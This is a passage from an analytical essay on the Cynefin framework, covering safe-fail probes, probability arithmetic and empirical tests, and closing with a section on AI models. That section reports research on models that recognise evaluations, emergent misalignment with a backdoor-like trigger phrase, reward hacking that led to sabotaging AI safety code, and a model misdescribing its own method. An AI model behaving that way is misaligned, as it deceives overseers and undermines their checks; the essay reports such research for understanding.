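Finally, the group sorts its planned actions by Cynefin domain, and those in the complex domain become probes. Chris Corrigan, who uses Cynefin in programme development, explains that the outcome of a probe doesn't matter much, because its purpose is to teach people about the context they work in.

Snowden's *7 principles of intervention in complex systems* (Cynefin Company, 2012) recommends running several probes in parallel, based on competing theories. Several theories usually fit the facts of a complex situation, and further analysis cannot pick the right one. On the ward, nurses might fear blame, see no point in reporting, or not recognise a near miss when it happens. The head nurse could test the first theory by describing one of her own mistakes every Monday. A named manager could test the second by answering each report within a day, and a trainer could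 test the third with a five-minute quiz at handover. If every probe assumed fear of blame but nurses were actually tired of being ignored, the ward would learn very little.

Each probe must also be safe to fail and coherent, meaning that people can give good reasons for trying it. Snowden wants some probes to fail, because a group whose probes all succeed has tried only what it already half knew. People should start a probe only if they can see its effects in real time, or at least soon enough to correct them. They should also decide beforehand how to amplify a good result, perhaps with money or more wards, and how to dampen a bad one, because whoever launched a failing probe will be tempted to ask for more time.

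An earlier post, the Cynefin Company's *Safe-fail probes* (2007), describes how a group can choose its probes. Before opinions harden, everyone whose idea has even a remote chance of being true or useful designs a probe that fits it, though the probe doesn't have to prove the idea. The others estimate its cost and challenge it, but reject it only if resources are short. Snowden claims that this greatly reduces conflict, plausibly because a surgeon who thinks the head nurse is wasting her time gets a probe of his own and so has less reason to block hers. But running many probes takes up staff attention. *Vector theory of change* counts "initiative fatigue" against large programmes, but thirty nurses who face twenty small experiments may feel it too.

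The 2007 post also has a rule for complicated problems. If experts could find the answer but it would take too long, the group should move the problem to the complex domain and probe. This is practical, but it means a problem can be classed as complex because analysis takes too long, even when the relationship between its cause and effect is stable.

### Three questions that narrow the list

Snowden and Rancati's guide and the wiki's *Safe to fail probes* both give three questions for choosing where to intervene. People ask each question only about the ideas that passed the previous one.

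The ward's managers start with what they can change: the form, the handover, who answers the reports, and whether to publish the names of staff who make mistakes. They can't change national pay scales or a consultant's temperament.

Then they ask where they can monitor the effect. They can listen to handovers and count the replies to reports. They reject "Encourage openness at annual appraisals" because appraisals are private and happen once a year.

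The last question is where the managers can readily amplify success or dampen failure. Publishing names easily satisfies the earlier questions, since the managers could do it this afternoon and see the effect by tomorrow, but nobody can make people forget a name they have read.

How soon managers need to dampen a probe's unwanted effect depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm doubles every week, and managers need two weeks to notice it and a third to stop it, it will grow to eight times its original size, so they should judge the probe by whether they could tolerate that larger harm. For effects that appear only after years, *Safe to fail probes* recommends looking for tests that can be run early, trying ideas in a simulation game with human players, or running several experiments over perhaps ten years and adjusting them along the way. Early results are a proxy for the outcome people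 care about, and they may be misleading.

### Testing an idea before trying it

*Safe to fail probes* tells people to drop any idea that is incoherent with natural science, which is the first of five tests in the wiki's *Tests for coherence*. This test includes what scientists know about how people decide, so a scheme that relies on every nurse reading the full proposal and calculating her own interest would fail it. The second test is whether similar approaches have helped people understand a situation before. Past cases can justify a trial but cannot serve as a recipe, and people should also look for cases that contradict the idea. The third test is whether the probe is a plausible next step from where the organisation is now. For example, a hospital where nobody dares to correct a surgeon is not ready for public debates about surgeons' errors.

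The fourth test is ritual dissent, in which other people attack the proposal in successive rounds and its supporters rework it. The fifth, MassSense, uses SenseMaker to put the idea to a large number of people and plot how they interpret it. This is hardly a test, because a dominant cluster of opinion and a small cluster of outliers both count as reasons to go ahead. It may be useful for finding people who have noticed something the rest have missed.

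*Tests for coherence* is also muddled about which tests a probe has to pass. It describes the first two as necessary, then adds that an exploratory probe may have no necessary conditions. The sensible reading is that coherence is an easy standard to meet. Three theories about the ward can all be coherent while contradicting each other, and Snowden wants them all tried. A coherent idea may well be false, but it is worth risking a small loss to explore.

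### Pilots, controlled experiments and fail-safe design

People often use "probe" and "pilot" interchangeably. According to Shapiro's *Pilots Are Not Experiments*, a pilot typically tests whether a solution will work at a larger scale. Managers who run one already believe they have the answer. For example, they need a pilot if the text-message form works on one ward and they want to know whether the hospital's phone system can handle it on forty.

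A controlled experiment measures the effect of one change. *Introduction and Motivation*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on online experiments, describes one at the search engine Bing, in which some users saw advertisements in their original form and others saw them with longer titles. In the most common design, software assigns users at random and keeps each one in the same group, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the titles. This works when there are many people who don't influence each other. A ward of thirty nurses has few people, and the control group will soon hear about any new scheme being tested.

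Doyle recommends comparing parallel probes with one another rather than with a group left alone. She wants to avoid the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to the novelty of an intervention rather than to the intervention itself. Her argument is only half right. Suppose that the change people observe after probe *i* is

*yᵢ = eᵢ + n + d*,

where *eᵢ* is the real effect of the probe, *n* the effect of novelty and *d* whatever would have happened anyway. Subtracting the result of one probe from that of another gives *e₁ − e₂*, because novelty and drift cancel out. Managers therefore learn which probe did better. They do not learn whether either did any good, since both real effects could be zero or negative. If one probe is more of a novelty than the other, even the ranking can be wrong. Leaving one ward alone would at least help to estimate the drift, so where managers have a spare ward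 they should probably use both comparisons.

Fail-safe design has a different aim from all of these. In everyday engineering, the term often describes a device that goes into a safe state when it breaks, like a train brake that clamps on when it loses pressure. Snowden and his colleagues use it for a design that is not supposed to fail at all, and this usage is older than Cynefin. Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, credit the contrast to their colleague W.C. Clark, who coined it in 1974 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. They define the expected loss from a collapse as its probability times its cost:

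*L = p × C*.

A fail-safe policy is meant to lower the probability of failure, *p*, while a safe-fail policy is meant to lower the loss when failure happens, *C*. A 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. Cutting the chance to 1% or the possible loss to 10 reduces the expected loss to 1, but after the first change somebody can still lose 100. Jones and colleagues add that success in lowering *p* has encouraged engineers to build ever larger systems, whose rare failures do more damage. They still recommend fail-safe design for the parts of a system that people know well and can control. A hospital ward needs the same mixture, with reliable oxygen valves and a reporting scheme that can fail safely.

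### What twenty probes can and cannot buy

The case for running many probes rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a hospital runs 20 independent probes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that a given probe fails is 0.9, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88*.

The hospital should expect two successes and eighteen failures. It is quite likely to find something that works, though an executive who counted failures would call the result a disaster. In another post for the Cynefin Company, Snowden favours such a portfolio over a one-time bet on a forecast. But this calculation makes the portfolio look better than it is in several ways.

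Each extra probe raises both the chance of a discovery and the chance of harm. If each of twenty probes carries a 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the harm is ruin, a loss that allows no further trial, the results of the other nineteen probes cannot make up for it.

A small probe can still cause large losses. The Joint Research Centre's guide gives the example of the 102 cane toads that people released in Australia in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugarcane. The toads failed to reduce the beetles, and because they bred, even this small release did massive damage to the country's wildlife.

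Jones and colleagues use a simple model to show another way in which a small push can do great damage. Let *x* be something worth keeping high, such as the living coral on a reef, and *b* the pressure on it, such as the number of starfish that eat it. On the model's arbitrary scale, *x* settles where

*x − x³ = b*.

When *b* is 0, a healthy reef sits at *x* = 1, and raising *b* by 0.01 lowers *x* to about 0.995. When *b* is 0.38, the reef sits at about 0.63, and the same increase lowers *x* to about −1.16, because the equation has no healthy solution once *b* exceeds roughly 0.385. Returning *b* to 0.38 does not restore the reef, which recovers only when *b* falls below about −0.385. Jones and colleagues observe that a collapse at least shows managers where the threshold was, but that knowledge is of little use if they can't restore what they lost.

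Clark, Jones and Holling (1979), in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, add that managers' actions can move the edge closer, and that past success can leave an institution too inflexible to react in time. So a long run of harmless probes is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe than it seems.

The sum also assumes that the probes succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption, such as that nurses trust the head nurse, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each probe has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can work. Each probe still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among the twenty is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 49%. Adding more probes of the same kind cannot raise it above 50%. This is a strong argument for Snowden's rule about competing theories, because probes based on the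 same idea can all fail together.

Probes in the same system can also affect one another. Clark and colleagues studied the spruce budworm, an insect that destroys forests in New Brunswick, and found that certain viruses, which kill few budworms by themselves, might have dramatic potential when combined with other controls. Managers who tested each measure separately would have dropped the viruses. Clark and colleagues found the combination partly because they could try policies in a simulation of the forest. Analysis can evidently be useful in a complex system even if it cannot forecast the outcome.

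Finally, the calculation includes successes that nobody notices. If managers recognise only half of the successes, the chance of seeing at least one drops to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They can also mistake failures for successes. If one failure in ten looks like a success, they will on average amplify one real success and 1.8 failures. Snowden's requirement that the effects of every probe be observable therefore matters at least as much as the number of probes.

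Even the 10% is doubtful, because in the complex domain nobody has a stable record to calculate it from, and a probe that worked on one ward may work differently when managers extend it to forty. The arithmetic is useful mainly for comparing portfolios and showing which weaknesses can spoil one.

### A trial at the European Commission

Stephen Quest, who described his own use of the framework as superficial, tried something more ambitious when he took over the European Commission's IT department in 2013. He contacted Snowden and ran an internal pilot that used Cynefin techniques to collect and map the stories the department's customers told about IT. In his foreword to the crisis guide, Quest writes that the stories were relevant and helped shape the strategy for improving what customers got. But the department did not build the method into its routine work, and Quest calls his efforts to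 spread it "an interesting side project".

This is an unusually frank report from a supporter, and it is evidence that story mapping can inform strategy in a large bureaucracy. He gives no figures and doesn't compare the mapping with an ordinary customer survey, which might have found the same complaints. His account also covers only the mapping, not whether parallel probes work. Williams, Aveiro and colleagues (2024) studied probes more directly in *A Tinkerer's Mindset*, using virtual workshops and interviews about their role in systems engineering. They call their study limited, and interviews can show how engineers might use probes but not whether probes improve project outcomes.

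## Is the framework sound, and has it been tested?

The evidence for Cynefin as a whole has much the same weakness as the interviews with engineers about probes. Kurtz and Snowden developed it through action research, in which researchers work on a client's problem and study what happens as they go. They claim that its value lies less in "logical arguments or empirical verifications" than in its effect on users. This doesn't quite exempt the framework from testing, because whether people decide better after using it is also an empirical question. A test wouldn't have to prove that the domains exist, but it would have to show that managers who think in domains do better than managers who don't.

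Managers also act on the advice attached to each domain, which can be wrong. If a consultant tells a hospital manager that her problem is complex, she will stop analysing and start probing, so she has good reason to ask what would make that classification correct.

### Are the domains in the world or in the observer?

Kurtz and Snowden write that the framework has three ontological states (order, complexity and chaos), meaning three ways things can really be. But in the same paper they write that it is about perception and understanding, not "objective" reality.

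People who learn the framework often ask why the names don't run from known to unknowable. Kurtz and Snowden reply that they mixed the names on purpose, because people make sense of the ordered and unordered sides differently. On the ordered side, what matters is whether people can use an answer now or must spend time finding it. On the unordered side, it is whether patterns can already form or somebody has to calm things down first. "Known" also doesn't refer to what one person knows. Someone who wonders how fish sleep may have no idea where to look, but can guess that somebody knows.

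This clears up the vocabulary but leaves a problem. Kurtz and Snowden imagine one group placing the influence of the internet on globalisation in the complex domain and another placing it in the complicated domain. They say both groups would learn something about their perspectives. No doubt they would, but the first group will then run probes while the second commissions a study. If domains were only perceptions, neither group could be mistaken, and it would make no sense to warn anyone that analysis fails in the complex domain.

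Kurtz and Snowden use an Indian folk tale in which a wise man pretends to be mad to escape an impossible royal demand. He is probing, in the hope that his odd behaviour will produce the pattern he wants. The courtiers, who live by strict custom, see only chaos because they assume no sane man would risk being beheaded for faking madness. The tale shows that perceptions matter to strategy, but the trick works only because the courtiers are wrong.

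Simon French, a British statistician and decision analyst, ties a problem's domain more closely to the observer. His paper *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis* (French 2012), which appeared in the *Journal of the Operational Research Society* in 2013, sketches the growth of science as a journey through the domains. People start out ignorant, in chaos. They enter the complex domain when they notice some causes and the complicated domain when they build models, and finally they can predict without new data. French calls the sketch naive, but it makes a problem's domain depend on how much people have learned, whereas Kurtz and Snowden insist that some situations lack order for reasons unrelated to poor investigation.

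Users therefore disagree about what belongs in each domain. Kurtz and Snowden assign complexity theory to the complex domain. French puts most of complexity science on the ordered side, because a model, however intricate, encodes causes that people already understand. He also thinks simulation has no place in the complex domain, where people don't understand cause and effect well enough to simulate them. Palm (2018), in *Hyper Space Exploration*, recommends simulation for exactly that domain. In one example, he compares designs for electric cars and finds that four-wheel drive gives roughly 15% more lateral stability than two-wheel drive when each has its best controller. The physics of a car does not change when somebody simulates it, so Kurtz and Snowden would presumably call this problem complicated. Palm calls it complex because engineers lack experience of such designs.

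Kurtz and Snowden use simulation to explore possibilities but not to recommend actions, because people, unlike simulated ants, switch between identities, change the rules they live by and react to events on the other side of the world.

Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, set aside the question of what is real and list Cynefin as one of several ways to classify uncertainty. This approach is enough for choosing a statistical method. For strategy, it seems better to treat placing a system in a Cynefin domain as a judgement that particular people make for a particular purpose, and that can turn out to be false.

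### Can anyone show that a placement was wrong?

If a complex pattern makes sense only afterwards, people may be able to confirm only afterwards that it was complex. Comparing a Pólya urn, where each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, with a biased coin shows how serious this problem is. The coin's bias was chosen at random in advance, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coin resembles a complicated problem because the answer exists from the start and patient counting will reveal it, while the urn resembles a complex one because the draws create the answer.

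Suppose that an observer sees the sequence red, red, blue. The chance of getting it from the urn is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of getting it from the coin is the average of *p*²(1 − *p*) over all values of *p*, which is also 1/12. The two chances agree for every sequence, however long. With *r* reds and *b* blues, both equal

*r*! *b*! / (*r* + *b* + 1)!

An observer with a million results from a single run therefore can't tell whether the answer was fixed from the start. A hospital ward also has only one history. If near-miss reports fall, an expert can attribute the drop to a cause that was always present, Snowden can say that the pattern settled by accident, and both explanations may fit the record equally well.

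A second run would distinguish the coin from the urn, since the same coin settles at the same share again and a fresh urn probably settles at a different one. Managers can't restart a ward, but they can have experts write down forecasts and then try one scheme on several similar wards. Suppose they try it on four wards that don't influence each other, and each has a 90% chance of responding as forecast if the problem is complicated and a 50% chance if it is complex. The chance that all four respond as forecast is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if the problem is complicated and 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if it is complex, so that result favours "complicated" by roughly ten to one. If only two do, the result favours "complex" by about eight to one.

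People can refute a placement if they say beforehand what would count against it. Kurtz and Snowden's placement exercise has no such step, which makes their advice very hard to refute. If analysis works, the group can say the problem was complicated, and if it fails, they can say the problem was complex all along. If probes fail, they can say that some probes are supposed to. A defender can reply that Cynefin is a way of holding a conversation and makes no predictions. That is fair up to a point, but the people in the conversation then spend money on one method rather than another.

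### When "complex" becomes an excuse

A manager who doesn't want to pay for a study, or to be held to a forecast, can always say that the problem is complex. Snowden's rule gives such managers a justification, because it lets a group treat a complicated problem as complex when analysis would take too long. Kurtz and Snowden try to prevent this. They complain about the "misplaced zeal" of popular business books on complexity, and argue that methods for ordered problems get stronger once people stop using them where they don't fit.

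French has a better reply, because he specifies what analysis people can still do in each domain.

| Domain | Support that French thinks analysts can offer |
|---|---|
| Clear | Databases, forecasts, simulation, expert systems |
| Complicated | Statistical inference, optimisation models, simulation, decision trees |
| Complex | Exploratory data analysis, expert judgement, scenario planning, simple models of what people value |
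| Chaotic | Trial and error |

French is most concerned with the contrast between exploratory analysis, in which people plot and sort data to look for patterns, and confirmatory analysis, in which they test a stated hypothesis or estimate a quantity in a model they already trust. Confirmatory analysis requires situations that repeat. In the complex domain, he regards significance tests as suggestive at best. He is troubled by how many articles in leading management journals apply elaborate tests to plainly complex matters and then follow the results mechanically.

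French still sees a use for analysts. When he advised on long-term policy after the Chernobyl accident, he used a model with only six attributes and no treatment of uncertainty. He doesn't claim that it described the world faithfully, but it helped the decision makers discuss their aims. He and his colleagues have also explored building a separate decision model for each of a few scenarios. A hospital could compare its reporting schemes in a future where nurses trust management and in one where they don't, without assuming that these are the only possible futures. French also argues that people need help with their own preferences. They know from experience what they want in a familiar situation, but in a new one they have to work it out.

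Parts of the table are dated. French limited artificial intelligence to the ordered domains because it needed large training sets, a view he formed before today's general-purpose language models. However, French (2025) again uses Cynefin in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, written for the Royal Statistical Society's September 2026 conference, to discuss when exploratory and confirmatory studies are appropriate. He argues that scientists pay too little attention to uncertainties they can't express as probabilities.

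Dent and colleagues find that people's reasons for refusing to put probabilities on an uncertainty are often unsound, since the complaint that a probability is subjective applies equally to any other number. They are responding to misreadings of the economist Frank Knight, but the point also applies to a manager who refuses to estimate anything because the situation is complex. A head nurse can say that she is 60% sure a new form will bring in more reports, try it, and track how often her estimates are right.

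### A difference of kind or of degree?

Even with good records, some problems will fall near the line between complicated and complex, and that line may be arbitrary. French treats the framework's boundaries as soft. Kurtz and Snowden concede that any boundary can be seen as a gradient and any gradient as a boundary, although Snowden later described the line between complicated and complex as a phase shift.

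The urn can help here as well. Suppose that it starts with *N* red and *N* blue balls instead of one of each. The standard deviation of the final share of red, a measure of how widely it varies from run to run, is

1 / (2√(2*N* + 1)).

With one ball of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is about 0.29, and any outcome is possible. With 500 of each it is about 0.016, so the share almost always ends between 47% and 53%, and an expert could forecast it quite well. The rule never changes and there is no value of *N* at which the urn stops being complex, but the sensible strategy for a small *N* differs from the one for a large *N*. Similarly, blood pressure rises smoothly, but doctors must choose a level at which to prescribe.

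This supports defending the boundary, but only as a practical line. People should therefore treat a placement near the line as tentative, and perhaps run a short analysis and a small probe at the same time. Some real systems do change abruptly, such as a reef that collapses when the pressure on it passes a threshold, so the boundary may be sharp in some cases and gradual in others.

### Problems that leaders refuse to see

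All these objections assume that leaders want to understand their problem, which Emiliani doubts in *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, a blog post from December 2023. He writes about lean management, the approach that grew out of Toyota's production system, and thinks Cynefin is useful but wrong about leaders. They may ignore a problem to protect their pay, reputation or political capital. He adds a "Closed" domain in which leaders sense, categorize and divert: they notice something distasteful, judge how threatening it is, and send people to work on something else. He argues that workers can't do this on their own authority, so leaders and workers need separate versions of the framework.

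Snowden replied online that the idea was "as confused as ever" and called it a conspiracy theory, which is not much of a counterargument. A better one is that the other domains describe how cause and effect behave, while the Closed domain describes a refusal to look at a problem. A leader can ignore a clear problem as easily as a complex one, so Closed doesn't belong beside the others. But Emiliani's complaint does bear on the evidence, because managers who hire a consultant to run a Cynefin workshop have usually already admitted that something is wrong. Their satisfaction afterwards is little evidence of how the method would work with managers who haven't.

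### Counting one startup's decisions

*Amidst Uncertainty* (Kemell, Ventilä and colleagues, 2019) used the framework to check a common belief that software startups work in conditions close to chaos. The study followed a Finnish startup that wanted to replace business cards with a wristband. The startup's founder, who was also one of the researchers, recorded a video diary of the company's decisions for six months in 2018, with a break in the summer. The researchers extracted 136 decisions from the diary. The founder and a colleague then independently assigned each one to a domain, using written criteria such as how quickly people had to decide and how soon the effects would show. They agreed on 89 (65.4%). The colleague accepted the founder's choice for some of the rest after reading the founder's reasons, and settled the last 22 with a third researcher.

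Kemell and colleagues classed 63 decisions as clear, 46 as complicated, 21 as complex and none as chaotic. They conclude that only 15.4% of the decisions required experiment, and that existing good or best practice could have settled the other 84.6%. The second figure is a little too high, because the clear and complicated decisions add up to only 109, or 80%. It also includes six others, presumably the founder's choices about personal time, which the researchers discuss under disorder.

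The result is a useful check on people who call everything complex, but it shows less about startups than it seems to, because it counts ordering a display banner and deciding how long to carry on without funding as one decision each. The 21 complex decisions included how to find money, assemble a team and test the product idea, and a company can get every routine decision right and still fail on one of those. Kemell and colleagues admit that the classification also depends on the level of detail. They class the decision to seek funding as clear, but getting it could fall anywhere from clear to chaotic. Their criteria also count slowness and a large number of options as signs of complexity, although a slow decision with many options may involve no emergent pattern.

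The 65% agreement between the two coders may be the most informative result in the study. Coders who assigned domains at random in the final proportions would have agreed on about 35% of the decisions, so 65% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Managers in a meeting are unlikely to agree more often, since the coders were researchers with written criteria and one of them had made the decisions.

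Kemell and colleagues did not set out to test whether Cynefin improves decisions, and had no comparison group. French's evidence on that point comes from his own workshops, where he sketches the domains and asks people to place their issues in them. He reports that the discussion "has always been enlightening". He also argues persuasively that the authorities at Chernobyl kept treating a social crisis as a technical one and lost the public's trust. But he made that diagnosis in hindsight, and he grants that people could discuss all his examples without Cynefin.

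A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign teams with a real decision to make to spend half a day on either the placement exercise or another structured discussion. Comparing Cynefin with no discussion at all would be a poor test, because half a day spent talking about a problem probably helps whatever the method. The strategy pyramid, which sorts decisions into strategic, tactical and operational, would be a good comparison because French at first saw little advantage in Cynefin over it. Each team would record its decision and what it expected to happen, and a year later assessors who did not know which method the team had used would rate the results.

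The main obstacle is the number of teams required. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/*d*² teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation therefore takes 64 teams per group, and a fifth takes 400. A large government could manage the smaller trial, but a consultant with one client could not. French's doubts about confirmatory statistics in the complex domain are no reason to skip the trial, because researchers can repeat the half-day as often as they like, even though each team's problem may be unique. If the teams with the pyramid did just as well, the benefit that Kurtz and Snowden describe would come from the conversation rather than the domains.

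## Are AI models complicated or complex?

Engineers can restart an AI model and see whether it settles into the same pattern, which managers can't do with a hospital ward. This test distinguishes a biased coin, which approaches the same proportion of heads in every long run, from a Pólya urn, whose long-run mix of colors depends on the early draws and so can differ between runs. A finished model behaves like the coin, but its training behaves in some respects more like the urn.

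A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

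### What engineers can inspect, repeat and forecast

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that researchers should study generative models as complex systems, but it also supplies much of the case for calling them complicated. Researchers know exactly what any single neuron will do with any input, because people specified the calculation. They can run the whole system as often as they like and record everything it does. A frozen model is the same after a million questions, like the Ferrari that Snowden and Boone use as an example of a complicated system.

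In practice, outside researchers often have access only to models that a company hosts. Holtzman and colleagues note that these change from day to day and can give different answers to a query that should always get the same one. A more awkward problem is that nobody can observe a model's behaviour without giving it an input, and the input may reveal that it is a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Even a model that never changes could therefore behave well in tests and badly in use.

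Some results of training are regular too. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token on average. As they increased the computing power used in training, *C*, the loss, *L*, fell along a smooth curve, roughly

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) later showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its model, with 70 billion weights, beat one with 280 billion that had used about the same computing power. In the complicated domain, experts should be able to find errors like this by careful measurement, and others should be able to rely on the correction.

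OpenAI went further in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It forecast GPT-4's final loss quite accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and recorded a forecast of its score on a programming test before training ended. But the report also describes a task on which bigger models had done steadily worse. The models had to say whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds, and they tended to judge by how the bet had turned out. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but it got nearly every question right.

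### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argues that, as models grow, their average performance generally improves smoothly while particular abilities jump. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models at adding three-digit numbers was below 1% at 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects many such cases and calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results.

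Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is independently right with probability *p*, and the answer earns a mark only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump disappeared.

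The reply is persuasive about many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring. Users also often need the whole answer to be correct. For example, a nurse who asks for a drug dose gets no benefit from a number with only two of its three digits correct.

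Gradual scoring can help a forecaster only with tasks that somebody has already thought of. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which would summarise an article if the user typed "TL;DR" after it. Researchers found this behaviour by reading the model's output, not from a benchmark, and measured it only afterwards. Holtzman and colleagues also describe how engineers once built a special mechanism into networks so that they could copy names from an article into its summary. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, learned to copy without one. Meanwhile, networks designed to use very long texts often fail to do so.

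Complexity scientists do not treat suddenness as central to emergence. David Krakauer told the business newsletter The Generalist that the AI community misunderstands the concept. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which he wrote with John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, defines a property as emergent when a few higher-level variables can replace a detailed description of a system's parts, as temperature and pressure do for the molecules of a gas. By that standard, a surprising test score is weak evidence of emergence. Finding a simple quantity inside a network that governs much of its behaviour would be better evidence.

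### Training the same model a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) came close to running the coin-and-urn test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy trained on the same examples, and the training differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions of the same sort. The researchers then tested each copy on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

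The 100 models therefore resemble the coin in their average score and the urn in their handling of swapped sentences. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the models were interchangeable. BERT is tiny by present standards, and larger models may vary less. This is hardest to test on the most important models, because frontier models cost so much to train that developers seldom train one twice.

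Snowden's own criteria help less here. In *Dave Snowden*, an interview with the podcast host David Bent, he said a complex system has many agents, which have rich short-term interactions and no knowledge of the whole. He wasn't talking about AI models. A trained network could meet these criteria, since it has many neurons that interact, and none has information about the whole network. During training, however, the program uses the whole network's error to adjust each weight, which gives every weight a kind of information about the whole. The network therefore fits the criteria best after training, when it is fixed and repeatable, and worst during training, when most of the surprises arise.

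### Emergent misalignment

The most troubling surprises concern how broadly a model generalizes from its training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

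Their controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user explained that it was for a class on computer security, so the effect apparently depended on the implied intention rather than the code itself. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers unless the phrase appeared, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have passed it. Researchers whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication had not expected the main result.

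Others have since reproduced and extended this finding. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and found that up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. They saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% when they published their work in *Nature* in 2026.

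These researchers all chose bad data on purpose, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though it still cheated almost all the time.

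A surprising result like this does not prove that models are complex, because surprise depends on what researchers expected. Nobody predicted emergent misalignment, yet it recurs across models, datasets and laboratories, and changing the stated intention reliably weakens it. Patterns in the complex domain are not supposed to be that dependable. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A network can fit the bad examples by becoming bad in general or only in one area, such as medical advice. The general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. The researchers could produce the narrow version only by penalising changes in the model's other behaviour.

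### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and if it succeeded completely, a model would be complicated in the fullest sense. What would count as success isn't obvious, because anyone can already predict a frozen model perfectly by running it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of the output from the input, and measure the rule by how much uncertainty it removes:

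*I* = *H*(output) − *H*(output | rule).

Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers yes to half of all questions and no to the rest, so each answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. A rule that correctly predicts 90% of the answers, and is equally reliable for yes and no, leaves about 0.47 bits and so removes 0.53. A good explanation is short and removes a lot of uncertainty. A copy of the whole network removes all of it but is no shorter than the network itself.

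*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives short explanations for some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior. The researchers found that when the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", it used an internal feature for Texas. Replacing that feature with the one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". They also found that the model adds two numbers using one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, however, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

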